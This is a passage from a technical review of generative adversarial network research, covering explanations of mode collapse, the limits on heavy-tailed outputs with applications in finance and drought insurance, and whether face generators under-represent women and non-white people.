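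A limited discriminator cannot by itself explain the gap, because the discriminator had the same architecture with both losses. Its limits could still have made the classic loss more vulnerable to mode collapse. If so, one remedy is to give the discriminator information about several samples at once. Karras and colleagues, quoted by Huang and colleagues, tested this with a small "progressive" GAN, which learns low-resolution images before detailed ones. When its discriminator also received a measure of the variation within each batch, the number of modes rose only from 857 to 881. *PacGAN* reports much larger gains from packing, but with very different networks.

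The topological account does not predict the result either. The generator was a single continuous network, and it reached all 1,000 modes with the pairing loss, so continuity did not prevent the classic GAN from reaching them. The experiment does not show how many samples lay between modes, because the digit classifier labels every image.

### The effect on photographs

For photographs of faces, the architecture mattered more than the loss. The stripped-down StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. Switching to the pairing loss with both penalties lowered this to 11.65, and modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05. The new loss improved FID by only 6.5%, less than some of the fluctuations Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw within a single run.

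The finished model, R3GAN, had a recall of 0.49 on faces, compared with 0.43 for the full StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10, its recall was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, which had a slightly better FID. These figures suggest that R3GAN produces more variety than earlier GANs, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from the pairing loss, because the architectures also differ.

### Separating the loss from the slope limit

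On simpler data, limiting the discriminator's slope may be enough. *A New Formulation of Lipschitz Constrained With Functional Gradient Learning for GANs* (2025) combines three losses (original, WGAN and hinge) with several gradient penalties and compares them on a ring and a grid of Gaussian clusters. The penalties helped GANs converge to the clusters. This design separates the effect of the penalty from that of the loss better than most, because it varies the penalty while holding the loss constant.

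*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) reports how many clusters each method covered in a grid of 25. WGAN-GP and the paper's proposed method covered all 25 in each of three runs, while a GAN with the non-saturating loss averaged 6.0. WGAN-GP changes both the loss and the slope limit, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The count is also lenient, since a cluster counts as covered if even one sample falls within 0.15 of its centre.

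### Samples that move together

None of these comparisons changes the generator. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, did so in a simplified model that replaces the generator with a cloud of $N$ particles, each standing for one generated sample. In a real generator, all samples depend on the same weights, so an update that moves one sample also moves others. A function called the neural tangent kernel describes this coupling. For very wide generators with high-dimensional noise, Durr and colleagues argue that two numbers roughly summarise it. The number $g_1$ measures how strongly a particle responds to the discriminator's slope at its own position, and $g_2$ measures how strongly it responds to the slope at each other particle's position. A particle at $X_a$ then has velocity

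$$\dot X_a=\alpha\left[\frac{g_1-g_2}{N}\nabla D(X_a)+g_2\,\overline{\nabla D}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the generator's learning rate and $\overline{\nabla D}$ is the discriminator's average slope over all the particles. The first term moves each particle separately toward higher scores. The second pushes the whole cloud in one direction.

Durr and colleagues trained this model on the ring of eight clusters. With $g_2=0$, the 2,000 particles quickly split up and covered every cluster. With $g_2/g_1=1/5$, they stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely. Both runs used the same loss, a difference between average scores like WGAN's but with a penalty on the discriminator's weights instead of a slope limit. A loss of this form therefore does not prevent collapse on its own.

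Even weak coupling can keep the cloud together. Suppose the particles lie on a line, and the discriminator's score is V-shaped, with its lowest point inside the cloud. The slope on each side pushes particles away from the lowest point, but if one side has more particles, the average slope points toward that side and can drag the others along. The formula implies that the cloud splits only if the numbers of particles on the two sides differ by less than $(g_1-g_2)/g_2$. At $g_2/g_1=1/5$, a cloud of 2,000 particles splits only if the difference is less than 4.

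The discriminator therefore has to place its lowest score very precisely, which takes training. Durr and colleagues varied both the coupling and the number of discriminator steps per generator step, and found a clear transition between convergence and collapse. Stronger coupling required more discriminator steps. This fits Arjovsky and colleagues' argument that training the critic thoroughly protects against collapse.

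They also tested a penalty on the gradient that the discriminator passes to the generator's weights. In the particle model, it becomes

$$\beta\left[g_2\,\big|\overline{\nabla D}\big|^2+\frac{g_1-g_2}{N}\,\overline{|\nabla D|^2}\right]$$

up to a constant factor. The second part has the same form as R2, and the first limits the push on the cloud as a whole. At $g_2/g_1=0.275$, with five discriminator steps for each generator step, an intermediate penalty strength worked best. Weak penalties left the particles hopping between clusters, and very strong ones made convergence too slow. The Dirac-GAN responds to damping in the same way. Each run ended after 1,600 iterations, so a stronger penalty might have succeeded with more time.

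These results support the cycling account and offer another reason why nearly all the samples moved together when Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on the ring. However, the kernel in the particle model never changes, and training reuses the same noise vectors. Durr and colleagues also treat hopping as the defining sign of collapse, so their explanation may not apply to a generator that trains stably and covers 693 modes.

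### Are collapsed generators at a minimum?

Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues (2020) examined this question in *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss with respect to its weights. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves steeply upward in some direction. A negative eigenvalue means it curves downward in some direction, so the network is not at a minimum.

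Researchers trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss on MNIST and three similar datasets. On all four, the output began to collapse after about 25 passes through the data, around when the largest eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian started to rise. They examined the full set of eigenvalues on MNIST and found that the generator had negative ones throughout training, even after collapse. They concluded that the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, while the discriminator had reached a sharp minimum.

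This is evidence against Kodali and colleagues' proposal that collapsed GANs are at local equilibria. It is weaker evidence against Sun and colleagues' theorem, because the Hessian is computed with the discriminator fixed, while the theorem assumes that the discriminator readjusts after every change to the generator.

Durall and colleagues then tried to prevent collapse by changing only the optimiser. Their version, NuGAN, removes from each gradient $g$ the parts that lie along the $k$ most steeply curved directions $v_i$:

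$$g^*=g-\sum_{i=1}^k\langle g,v_i\rangle v_i$$

On MNIST, the average inception score rose from 4.30 to 7.14, and the samples stayed varied. The averages also rose on the other datasets, but the EMNIST figures contain an error, since the listed mean of 8.53 is higher than the listed maximum of 7.67.

Changing the optimiser gives better evidence than the correlation does that steep curvature contributes to collapse. But ignoring the steepest directions may also damp the cycling, so the result does not clearly favour one explanation. With NuGAN, the generator was also at a saddle point but had not collapsed, so being at a saddle point does not distinguish collapsed generators from others.

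### Variety within modes

Covering all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST does not rule out intra-mode collapse, which Lin and colleagues call many-to-one collapse because many noise vectors give nearly the same output. Their remedy, pairing regularization, is different from the relativistic pairing loss. It adds a network that receives a generated sample and a batch of $B$ noise vectors, and tries to identify the vector that produced the sample. Training rewards the generator when this network succeeds:

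$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}\big|_{j=i}}{\sum_{j=1}^B e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score for a match between sample $i$ and vector $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that scales the scores. If all the outputs are identical, the network can do no better than chance, and the loss cannot fall below $\ln B$.

Lin and colleagues tested the remedy with and without R1 on a mixture of Gaussian clusters:

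| Method | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.184 | 0.083 |
| R1 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| Pairing regularization | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.861 |

Each remedy helped on its own, but only the combination came close to matching the data. With R1 alone, the samples reached every cluster but bunched tightly within each. With pairing regularization alone, they spread out within clusters but missed one cluster. Missing modes and low variety within modes therefore seem to have at least partly different causes.

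When Lin and colleagues replaced the classic loss with the one from R3GAN in two synthetic tests, the samples still bunched. They show this only in plots, so the size of the effect is unclear. The cycling account does not predict this result, because R3GAN's R1 penalty provides damping. Neither does the local-optima account, because the relativistic pairing loss, as Sun and colleagues analyse it, is lowest when every data point has its own generated point.

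The limited-discriminator explanation fits the results better, because it explains how a generator with little variety can still score well. But these tests used two-dimensional data, where even a small discriminator should be able to detect bunched samples. The discriminator may have had the capacity to detect them but not learned to.

Rewarding differences between outputs does not alone ensure high coverage. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a GAN trained this way had a coverage of 0.46. StyleGAN2's coverage was much higher, even without pairing regularization.

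*VEEGAN* used a similar idea to pairing regularization in 2017. To guide the generator where the discriminator is flat, it adds a "reconstructor" network $F$ that turns samples back into noise. The basic objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|z-F(G(z))\|^2\big]+H(Z,F(X))$$

The first term is small when $F$ can recover the noise vector behind each generated sample. A generator can omit a cluster and still keep this term small if it maps each noise vector to a different output, which may be why pairing regularization alone left a cluster uncovered. The second term is a cross-entropy that is lowest when $F$ maps the real data $X$ to the same Gaussian distribution as the noise $Z$.

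A collapsed generator can still satisfy both of these terms. If it produces only one of two identical clusters, $F$ can map each cluster onto the whole Gaussian. In theory, the full method prevents this by adding a discriminator that compares pairs of samples and noise vectors.

VEEGAN had limited success on harder data. In the Stacked MNIST results that Huang and colleagues collected, VEEGAN covered 150 of the 1,000 modes, compared with 99 for DCGAN, 959 for WGAN-GP and 992 for PacGAN. These methods did not all use the same networks, so this is not a controlled comparison. But Xiao and colleagues found that VEEGAN covered nearly every cluster on the ring and the grid, which suggests that success on a few simple clusters does not reliably predict performance with 1,000 modes.

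### Independent tests of R3GAN

Other researchers have adopted R3GAN or its loss, but none appears to have published a replication of the four-way comparison on Stacked MNIST. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) use the pairing loss with approximations of R1 and R2 that need less compute. *Adversarial Flow Models* also adds a penalty to stop the discriminator's scores from drifting, since the pairing loss depends only on differences between scores. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos and repeats the original explanation of why it avoids collapse. These papers suggest that the loss is practical, but they do not test why it works.

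*When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (He, 2026) provides some independent evidence on stability. It adapted R3GAN to fill gaps in time series such as weather records, and training was stable. In eight runs that began with linear interpolation, however, the GAN raised the error by 0.7% on average. The study measured the accuracy of individual values, so it provides no evidence about mode coverage.

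*Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found relativistic GANs generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. With DCGAN networks on MNIST, the relativistic version's FID averaged 101.8 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs must have been far worse than others. On CIFAR-10, its FID averaged 21.0, with a standard deviation of only 1.7. These GANs did not use R3GAN's two penalties, so the result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a relativistic loss alone does not make training stable.

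## Do GANs lose the tails of a distribution?

The tails of a distribution matter more than its modes to anyone simulating floods or market crashes. Most GANs draw their noise from a Gaussian distribution, which limits the extremes they can produce, however long they train. In practice, though, some GANs produce too many extreme values.

### The Lipschitz tail bound

The limit depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol and Miot, 2021) starts from the half-space property that Tanielian and colleagues applied to gaps between modes. Of all the ways to divide Gaussian noise into two parts with fixed probabilities, a flat cut leaves the least probability near the border. Let $G$ be one number in the generator's output, such as the daily return on one share, and let $m$ be its median.

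At least half of the noise gives an output of $m$ or less. Call this region $A$. A noise vector within a distance $r$ of $A$ can raise the output to at most $m+Lr$, so any larger output needs noise more than $r$ away from $A$. By the half-space property, the probability of such noise is at most $1-\Phi(r)$, where $\Phi$ is again the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Setting $r=t/L$ and repeating the argument for low outputs gives

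$$P(|G-m|>t)\;\le\;2\left[1-\Phi(t/L)\right]\;\le\;2e^{-t^2/2L^2}$$

The number of noise dimensions does not appear, so a longer noise vector doesn't help. (The theorem as printed by Oriol and Miot has an exponent four times as large, which can't be right, because even $G(z)=z$ would break it. Engel and colleagues give the form above.)

For example, if $L=2$, at most 7.5 outputs in a million can lie more than 10 units from the median. A Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, puts about 2 samples in a thousand that far from the median, almost 300 times as many.

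A steeper generator can make up this shortfall. A constant of 3.3 is enough to match the Student distribution's share beyond 10, but matching its share beyond 100 takes a constant of 21, and beyond 1,000 it takes 167. No finite constant can match the whole tail. Engel and colleagues accept that the bound barely limits a GAN at the quantiles where people measure risk, because a moderate constant is enough there. The bound therefore doesn't show that a GAN will understate a one-in-a-thousand loss.

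### Bounded, Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise

In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) worked out which tails a GAN can produce from each kind of noise. If the noise is bounded, as uniform noise is, a Lipschitz generator's output is bounded too. They trained a GAN of this kind on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which are so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. All of its samples lay between −15 and 15, whereas a single standard Cauchy distribution puts about 4% of its values outside that range. A bounded layer inside the network, such as a sigmoid, also bounds the output, even if the noise is unbounded.

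Gaussian noise removes the cut-off but leaves the tails thin. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces, so far enough out in any direction, it only shifts and rescales the noise. The output's tail is therefore Gaussian unless the output is bounded. Some developers train on the logarithms of the data and exponentiate the output, which gives lognormal tails. This did better in the Cauchy test but still produced too few extreme values.

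To compare tails, statisticians use the generalised Pareto distribution. Above a high threshold $u$, most common distributions come to resemble it:

$$P(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ is the tail index. A positive index means the tail follows a power law. The index is 1 for a Cauchy distribution, ⅓ for the Student distribution above, and 0 for Gaussian and lognormal distributions. Oriol and Miot proved that if the output of a Lipschitz generator with Gaussian input noise has a tail index, the index cannot be positive.

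The Pareto GAN draws its noise from a generalised Pareto distribution whose tail index matches an estimate from the data. The network's last linear piece shifts and rescales this power-law tail, so the output has the same index. Raising an output to the power $\beta$ multiplies its index by $\beta$, which lets different variables have different tails.

The loss has to change as well. If the data have an index of 1 or more, their mean is infinite, and so is their Wasserstein distance from any generator with lighter tails. The same goes for the energy distance, which compares the average distance between real and generated samples with the average distances within each set:

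$$E(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

An estimate of the loss from a batch of samples is always finite, but its gradient can vary greatly between batches. Huster and colleagues replaced each distance $|x-y|$ with $|x-y|^{1/\gamma}$, which keeps the loss finite if $\gamma$ is larger than the tail index. With $\gamma=2$, an outlier's distance of 10,000 becomes 100.

They tested both changes on synthetic data with 1,000 variables, each with its own tail index. They measured the tail error as the area between the real and generated tails plotted on logarithmic scales.

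| Generator | Loss | Average tail error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Energy distance | 132 |
| Gaussian noise, output exponentiated | Energy distance between logarithms | 216 |
| Pareto noise | Energy distance | 197 |
| Pareto noise | Energy distance with roots | 28 |

Heavy-tailed noise without the new loss did worse than ordinary Gaussian noise. This agrees with Oriol and Miot, who note that GANs with such noise are hard to train and numerically unstable.

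The Pareto GAN also had the lowest tail error on four real datasets: intervals between keystrokes, Wikipedia page views, links in a social network and changes in share prices. On keystrokes its error was 21.1, compared with 59.5 for Gaussian noise. The researchers trained on less than 10% of the data and kept most of the rest for testing, so the models had to extrapolate to values more extreme than any in the training data.

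### Lost tails and lost modes

A generator with Gaussian noise cannot produce a power-law tail, whatever its weights. Mode collapse usually means that training has failed to find weights that would cover the data, even though they exist. The Pareto GAN failed in this second way when trained with the ordinary energy distance. Its noise allowed power-law tails on both sides, but when Huster and colleagues looked at some of its outputs, many were bounded on one side. Changing only the loss recovered the missing tail.

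Both problems can also arise in one generator from the same limit on its slope. For data on a line with density $g$, the increasing function $T$ that turns Gaussian noise into the data has slope

$$T'(z)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{g(T(z))}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise. The function has to be steep wherever the data are sparse. In an empty gap between modes, $g$ is zero and the function has to jump. In a heavy tail the data never run out, but they spread over ever longer distances, so the slope grows without limit. For the Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the slope is 1.1 at the centre, about 11 where the output is 10 and about 160 where it is 100. A generator that is not steep enough could fall short in both places.

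Engel and colleagues separated the two problems by choosing data with no gaps. They simulated share returns with a Merton jump-diffusion, in which prices change very little on most days and jump by a large amount on a few. The density has a deep trough between ordinary days and jumps but never reaches zero, so separated modes cannot explain any missing tails in this data. In the version fitted to S&P 500 shares, the function above has to stretch one unit of noise over 18 standard deviations of the data at the trough. In the most extreme version, it has to stretch it over 113.

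### How ordinary scores miss a lost tail

The energy distance, also a common score for trained models, is nearly insensitive to errors in the tails. In one dimension it equals twice the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the tail contributes a hundredth as much as an error of 1 point over an equally long stretch near the centre.

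Engel and colleagues provide a good example. They trained several generators on 10,000 simulated days of returns for 100 shares and compared the output with real S&P 500 returns from 1962 to 2026. One generator was a WGAN with a gradient penalty. For reference, they also resampled the training data, which means drawing training examples at random. These are the tail ratios (generated share divided by real share):

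| Threshold, in standard deviations | WGAN | Resampled training data | WGAN divided by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 3.27 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 4.23 | 0.007 |

The simulated training data had heavier tails than the real returns, so a generator that copied the training data perfectly would have ratios above 1. The last column adjusts for this. By that measure, the WGAN produced less than 1% as many six-standard-deviation moves as its training data contained.

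Yet the WGAN had a slightly better (lower) energy distance from the real returns than resampling did, 0.0188 against 0.0201. A continuous normalising flow, a model that learns a smooth reversible function from noise to data, had the best energy distance, 0.0136, but almost no tail, with a ratio of 0.01 at four standard deviations.

The ranking reversed when the methods were scored on large losses. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at the 1% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. Across 100 random portfolios, the WGAN's CVaR estimate was off by 31.5% on average, compared with 17.0% for resampling and 62.9% for the flow.

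The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, has the same weakness. On Huster and colleagues' keystroke data, it was 0.014 for the GAN with exponentiated output and 0.013 for the Pareto GAN, although the exponentiated version's tail error was almost twice the Pareto GAN's.

### When GANs overshoot

The WGAN did not always lose its tails. Engel and colleagues also tested it on simulated returns from the same model it was trained on, in four versions with rarer and larger jumps each time. They measured the severity by kurtosis, which rises as extreme values account for more of the variation. The table gives mean tail ratios over five random seeds, with standard deviations for the WGAN:

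| Kurtosis | WGAN, beyond 3 SD | WGAN, beyond 4 SD | Fitted Gaussian, beyond 3 SD | Fitted Gaussian, beyond 4 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1.19 ± 1.28 | 0.44 ± 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 378 | 3.82 ± 1.63 | 1.40 ± 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 756 | 3.04 ± 3.15 | 1.25 ± 1.58 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| 1,679 | 10.9 ± 2.41 | 6.80 ± 1.98 | 3.40 | 0.29 |

In the most extreme version, the WGAN produced about eleven times as many values beyond three standard deviations as it should have. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, because a generator with a very large Lipschitz constant can produce far too many moderately extreme values and still produce too few further out.

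Some of the excess at three standard deviations reflects the data more than the GAN. In the most extreme version, a share jumps on average once in 560 trading days, and almost all other values are close to zero. Fewer than 0.2% of the values lie beyond three standard deviations, which is less than in a Gaussian, so even a fitted Gaussian has a ratio of 3.40 there. A ratio above 1 at one threshold is therefore poor evidence that a generator has learned a heavy tail. The WGAN's ratio of 6.80 at four standard deviations is harder to attribute to the data, since the fitted Gaussian's ratio falls to 0.29.

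The variation between seeds is as worrying as the averages. In the mildest version, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which at 1.19 is close to ideal, so a risk manager who trained this WGAN once could get a model with almost no tail or one with several times too much.

These problems are not specific to GANs. The bound also applies to diffusion models and flows with Gaussian noise. In the most extreme version, a diffusion model overshot even more, with a ratio of 48.7 at three standard deviations. But flow matching, which also transforms Gaussian noise, had ratios between 1.01 and 1.12 in the two mildest versions. So a Lipschitz model can get the tails about right at these thresholds when the data are not too extreme.

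Engel and colleagues were testing their own method, a semi-discrete transport map, and it performed best. Its tail ratios stayed between 0.85 and 0.94 in all four versions and varied little between seeds. But resampling scored about 1.00 throughout, so a method can do well on this test by staying close to the training data. The transport method only interpolates, so it can't produce a loss on any share larger than the largest in its training set. The comparison did not include the Pareto GAN, which was built to extrapolate.

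The WGAN also did better than resampling and the transport method when trained on real returns from 1962–2004 and tested on those from 2005–2026. Its tail ratios fell from 0.66 at three standard deviations to 0.46 at six, while resampling's fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and the transport method's from 0.33 to 0.27. The test period included the crashes of 2008 and 2020, so a model faithful to the earlier data would understate the later tail. The WGAN probably did better because it exaggerated the tail of its training data. Its ratios varied widely between seeds, and its CVaR error was no better than resampling's (55% against 51%).

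### Training on measures of risk

Developers can also make the training loss more sensitive to extremes without changing the noise. Tail-GAN, a model for simulating returns on several assets, bases its training loss on Value-at-Risk, which is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a given small probability, and on Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR). It scores both measures on a set of benchmark portfolios, so the generator has to reproduce the portfolios' large losses as well as their ordinary days.

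Tail-GAN's generator is still a Lipschitz function of its noise, so the bound applies. Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* that this may limit Tail-GAN on heavy-tailed data. They tested Tail-GAN and six non-GAN models on several heavy-tailed targets. They measured tail error as the average logarithm of the ratio between generated and real probabilities at 20 thresholds within the top 5% of the data. An error of 0.69 means that the probabilities are typically wrong by a factor of two.

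Tail-GAN did badly on a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, where its error of 4.95 was the worst of the seven. On a Student distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, its error was 19.1, about what the formula gives when a model produces no samples in the top 5%. But Tail-GAN is meant to reproduce the risk of particular portfolios, and Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that they used it for something else.

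Their own method corrects a trained model's samples without retraining the model. It treats the samples as particles and moves them in small steps to reduce

$$D^L_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}(P)-\mathrm{CVaR}(Q)\big)^2$$

where $P$ is the target and $Q$ the current set of particles. The first term is a KL divergence estimated by a critic with a limited slope, and it moves the whole set toward the data. On its own it tends to stall before the tail is right, because so few samples lie there. The second term compares the average distance from the origin of the most extreme samples. If the particles' extremes are too close in, it pushes the outermost ones outward, and the push weakens as the difference shrinks.

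In the experiments, "most extreme" meant roughly the three largest samples. For one of the other models on the Cauchy data, widening the definition to the top 5% or 15% left the tail error about five times higher.

With one group of settings for every case, the correction lowered 55 of the 56 errors that they measured. The average reduction was 14-fold for the overall error and 9.8-fold for the tail error. For Tail-GAN, the tail errors changed as follows:

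| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy distribution in two dimensions | 4.95 | 0.04 |
| Neal's funnel, a standard synthetic test | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| Monthly returns on 25 share portfolios | 2.21 | 0.11 |
| Daily flow at 64 river gauges | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The reductions are impressive, but the researchers measured the errors against the same target samples they used to move the particles. A method that copied those samples would have zero error. The results therefore show that the correction can fit a known set of extremes, but not whether it can predict new ones. The correction also produces a fixed set of samples, equal in number to the target samples. It doesn't change the generator, so a user who wants more samples has to run the correction again.

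### Modelling the extremes separately

Another approach uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalised Pareto distribution, to supply a formula for the tail of each variable, so the GAN learns only what the formula leaves out. *Beyond the Norm*, a survey by Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), describes several models that combine the two. ExGAN, for example, lets the user choose how extreme a sample should be and can generate patterns of very heavy rainfall without a large collection of real ones. HTGAN uses heavy-tailed noise, as the Pareto GAN does, and has a guarantee on how well it can approximate the way extremes in different variables occur together. Lhaut, Rootzén and Segers (2025) report in *Wasserstein-Aitchison GAN for angular measures of multivariate extremes* that EV-GAN, which changes how a GAN with a one-layer ReLU network represents the data, outperformed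 a standard GAN on heavy-tailed data.

WA-GAN, a model proposed by Lhaut and colleagues, separates the total size of an observation from how that total is divided among the variables. It first puts all the variables on a common scale based on how rare each value is. Suppose that, on the same day, one stock has a loss it exceeds on one day in 300 and another has a loss it exceeds on one day in 100. The model represents that day as the pair (300, 100), then splits the pair into its total, 400, and each stock's proportion of that total, 0.75 and 0.25.

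The theory predicts that when the total is large, its size follows a known power law and is nearly independent of the shares. WA-GAN therefore draws the size from a Pareto distribution and trains a WGAN only on the shares, after converting them to coordinates that don't have to add up to 1. To generate an extreme day, it multiplies a size drawn this way by generated shares, then converts each number back to a loss with a generalised Pareto tail fitted to that variable. The network never has to produce a heavy tail, so the Lipschitz bound no longer matters for the size of the losses.

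Lhaut and colleagues compared WA-GAN with HTGAN and GPGAN, a successor to ExGAN, on simulated extremes in 10 and 50 dimensions and on daily returns for 30 industry portfolios. They report that WA-GAN performed well both at capturing how extremes occur together and at generating accurate new extreme samples.

WA-GAN trains only on the most extreme observations, of which there are few, so the networks have to be small. Lowering the threshold gives more data but makes the theory less accurate. WA-GAN also assumes that when one variable is extreme, none of the others is negligible by comparison. So it can't handle a crash in one share that leaves the rest of the market untouched, and a GAN of this kind could get every individual tail right but miss that sort of event entirely.

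### A drought generator for insurers

Insurers have reason to use GANs for rare events. In France, clay soils shrink during droughts and damage buildings, and whether a district qualifies for compensation depends on a soil wetness index. European solvency rules require insurers to estimate the 99.5% Value-at-Risk, a loss they should exceed in only one year out of 200. Official climate models provide only a few dozen simulations of the index for each scenario, too few for this estimate.

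Heranval, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance*, built a WGAN called SwiGAN that generates monthly maps of the index for the Grand Est region from weather projections, recent values and Gaussian noise. They trained it on data from 1960 to 2020 and generated 1,000 possible sequences up to 2050. In an intermediate climate scenario, simulated losses in the worst years exceeded €100 million, and the Value-at-Risk was close to €200 million. They estimate that a severe drought year now costs insurers in the region a few tens of millions of euros.

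The Lipschitz bound matters less here than whether SwiGAN generates very dry years with the right frequency, because the index generally stays between 0 and 1. The validation hardly tests that frequency. It compared generated and observed values over the 24 months of 2023 and 2024, using average errors and correlations. The correlation was above 0.85 in about 80% of locations, which shows that SwiGAN follows the seasons and the weather well.

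Average errors can even reward a lack of variety. If the generated values for a given month have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, their expected squared error against the observed value $y$ is

$$(y-\mu)^2+s^2$$

A generator that always returned $\mu$ would therefore score better than one that varied around it. SwiGAN's training creates a similar pressure by penalizing the average difference between generated and real maps, with a weight of 100. Heranval and colleagues added random noise inside the network to increase variety. They report that some generated sequences were drier or wetter than the observed ones but still realistic, and take this as a sign that the model avoided mode collapse. This shows that the output varies, but not that extremes occur with the right probabilities.

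In a test closer to the model's purpose, SwiGAN identified about 90% of the districts that qualified for compensation in the test period, and classified about 70% of all districts correctly. The researchers attribute the errors to a change in the official criteria. But eligibility depends on the driest month of each year, so the test period provides only two values for each location, and neighbouring locations tend to be dry together. Even the 61 years of training data would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a one-in-200-year drought.

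The record is too short for any test to confirm the 99.5% figure directly. A longer test period would let an insurer compare how often generated and observed values fall below less extreme thresholds, such as a one-in-ten-year drought. The insurer could also fit a generalised Pareto tail to the observed dry extremes and check whether SwiGAN's estimates agree with it.

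## Do GANs under-represent minority groups?

Examples can be rare in a dataset without being extreme. Photographs of American engineering professors show fewer women than men, but the women's faces are no more unusual than the men's. Developers often use GANs to make extra training data, so a generator that produced an even smaller share of women than the original photographs would add to the imbalance. Some early GANs did this. A more modern one kept the proportions of its training data, except when users sampled in a way that trades variety for quality.

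### Why a rare mode may be lost

A discriminator can learn that the generator is missing a class only by seeing that class among the real images and not among the generated ones. If a class makes up 1% of the data, about 53% of batches of 64 real images contain no example of it. At 0.1%, 94% of batches contain none. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem for the generator. The noise vectors that might produce a minority mode rarely come up in training, so the discriminator gives little feedback on them.

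The discriminator also gains little from learning to recognise a rare class. If a generator omits one class but is otherwise perfect, recognising that class raises the discriminator's score on the original value function by 0.18 when the class makes up 24% of the data, but by only 0.007 when it makes up 1%. Detecting flaws that appear in every generated image, such as blurred textures, raises the score much more.

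This explanation works best for very rare classes. Even those appear at their true rate over many batches, so small batches make the training signal noisy but don't bias it. If a group makes up 20% of the data, fewer than one in a million batches of 64 examples would contain none of it, so rarity within batches can't explain why a generator would lose most of that group.

In *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019), Zhong, Mo and colleagues attribute the problem to judging a generator by its overall distance from the data. In their example, 90% of the data follow a bell curve around 0, and the rest lie in two small clusters around −10 and 10. A generator that produces only the central curve has a total variation distance of at most 0.1 from the data, which looks small. Yet the two clusters, which contain 10% of the data, receive only about two in every billion generated samples.

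They propose a stricter standard, in which the generator's density $g$ must satisfy

$$g(x)\ge\psi\,p(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

where $p$ is the density of the data and $\psi$ is a constant between 0 and 1. To meet it, they train a series of generators. After each one, they double the weight of the data points it covers too thinly, and then train the next on the reweighted data. The final model picks one of the generators at random for each sample. A class with 1% of the data would have a 24% share after five doublings, so a later generator could hardly ignore it.

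The method guarantees coverage if each generator comes reasonably close to its own reweighted data, but the guarantee is loose. In Zhong and colleagues' worked example, the coverage threshold $\psi$ is 0.1, so a group could shrink to a tenth of its proper share and still count as covered.

### Two studies of faces

Jain and colleagues collected 17,245 photographs of faculty at leading US engineering schools, reduced them to 64 × 64 pixels, and trained DCGAN and the progressive GAN, ProGAN, for 50 passes through the data. Paid online raters then decided by majority vote whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features and whether its skin was white.

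The raters classed 20% of the real faces as feminine, but only 6.67% of DCGAN's. ProGAN did not show the same loss of feminine faces. The raters classed 24% of the real faces as non-white, compared with 1.33% of DCGAN's and 11.33% of ProGAN's.

These percentages imply 50 real images and 150 generated ones for each GAN, taken from three training runs. With those counts, a one-tailed test of two proportions reproduces both p-values printed for DCGAN, 0.0032 for gender and 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for skin colour. For ProGAN, the same test compares 17 of 150 with 12 of 50 and gives $z=2.20$ and a p-value of about 0.014, not the printed 0.00105. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with counts this small, gives 0.028. The evidence that ProGAN lost non-white faces is therefore much weaker than the printed p-value suggests. These tests also treat the 150 generated images as independent, although they come from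 only three trained generators.

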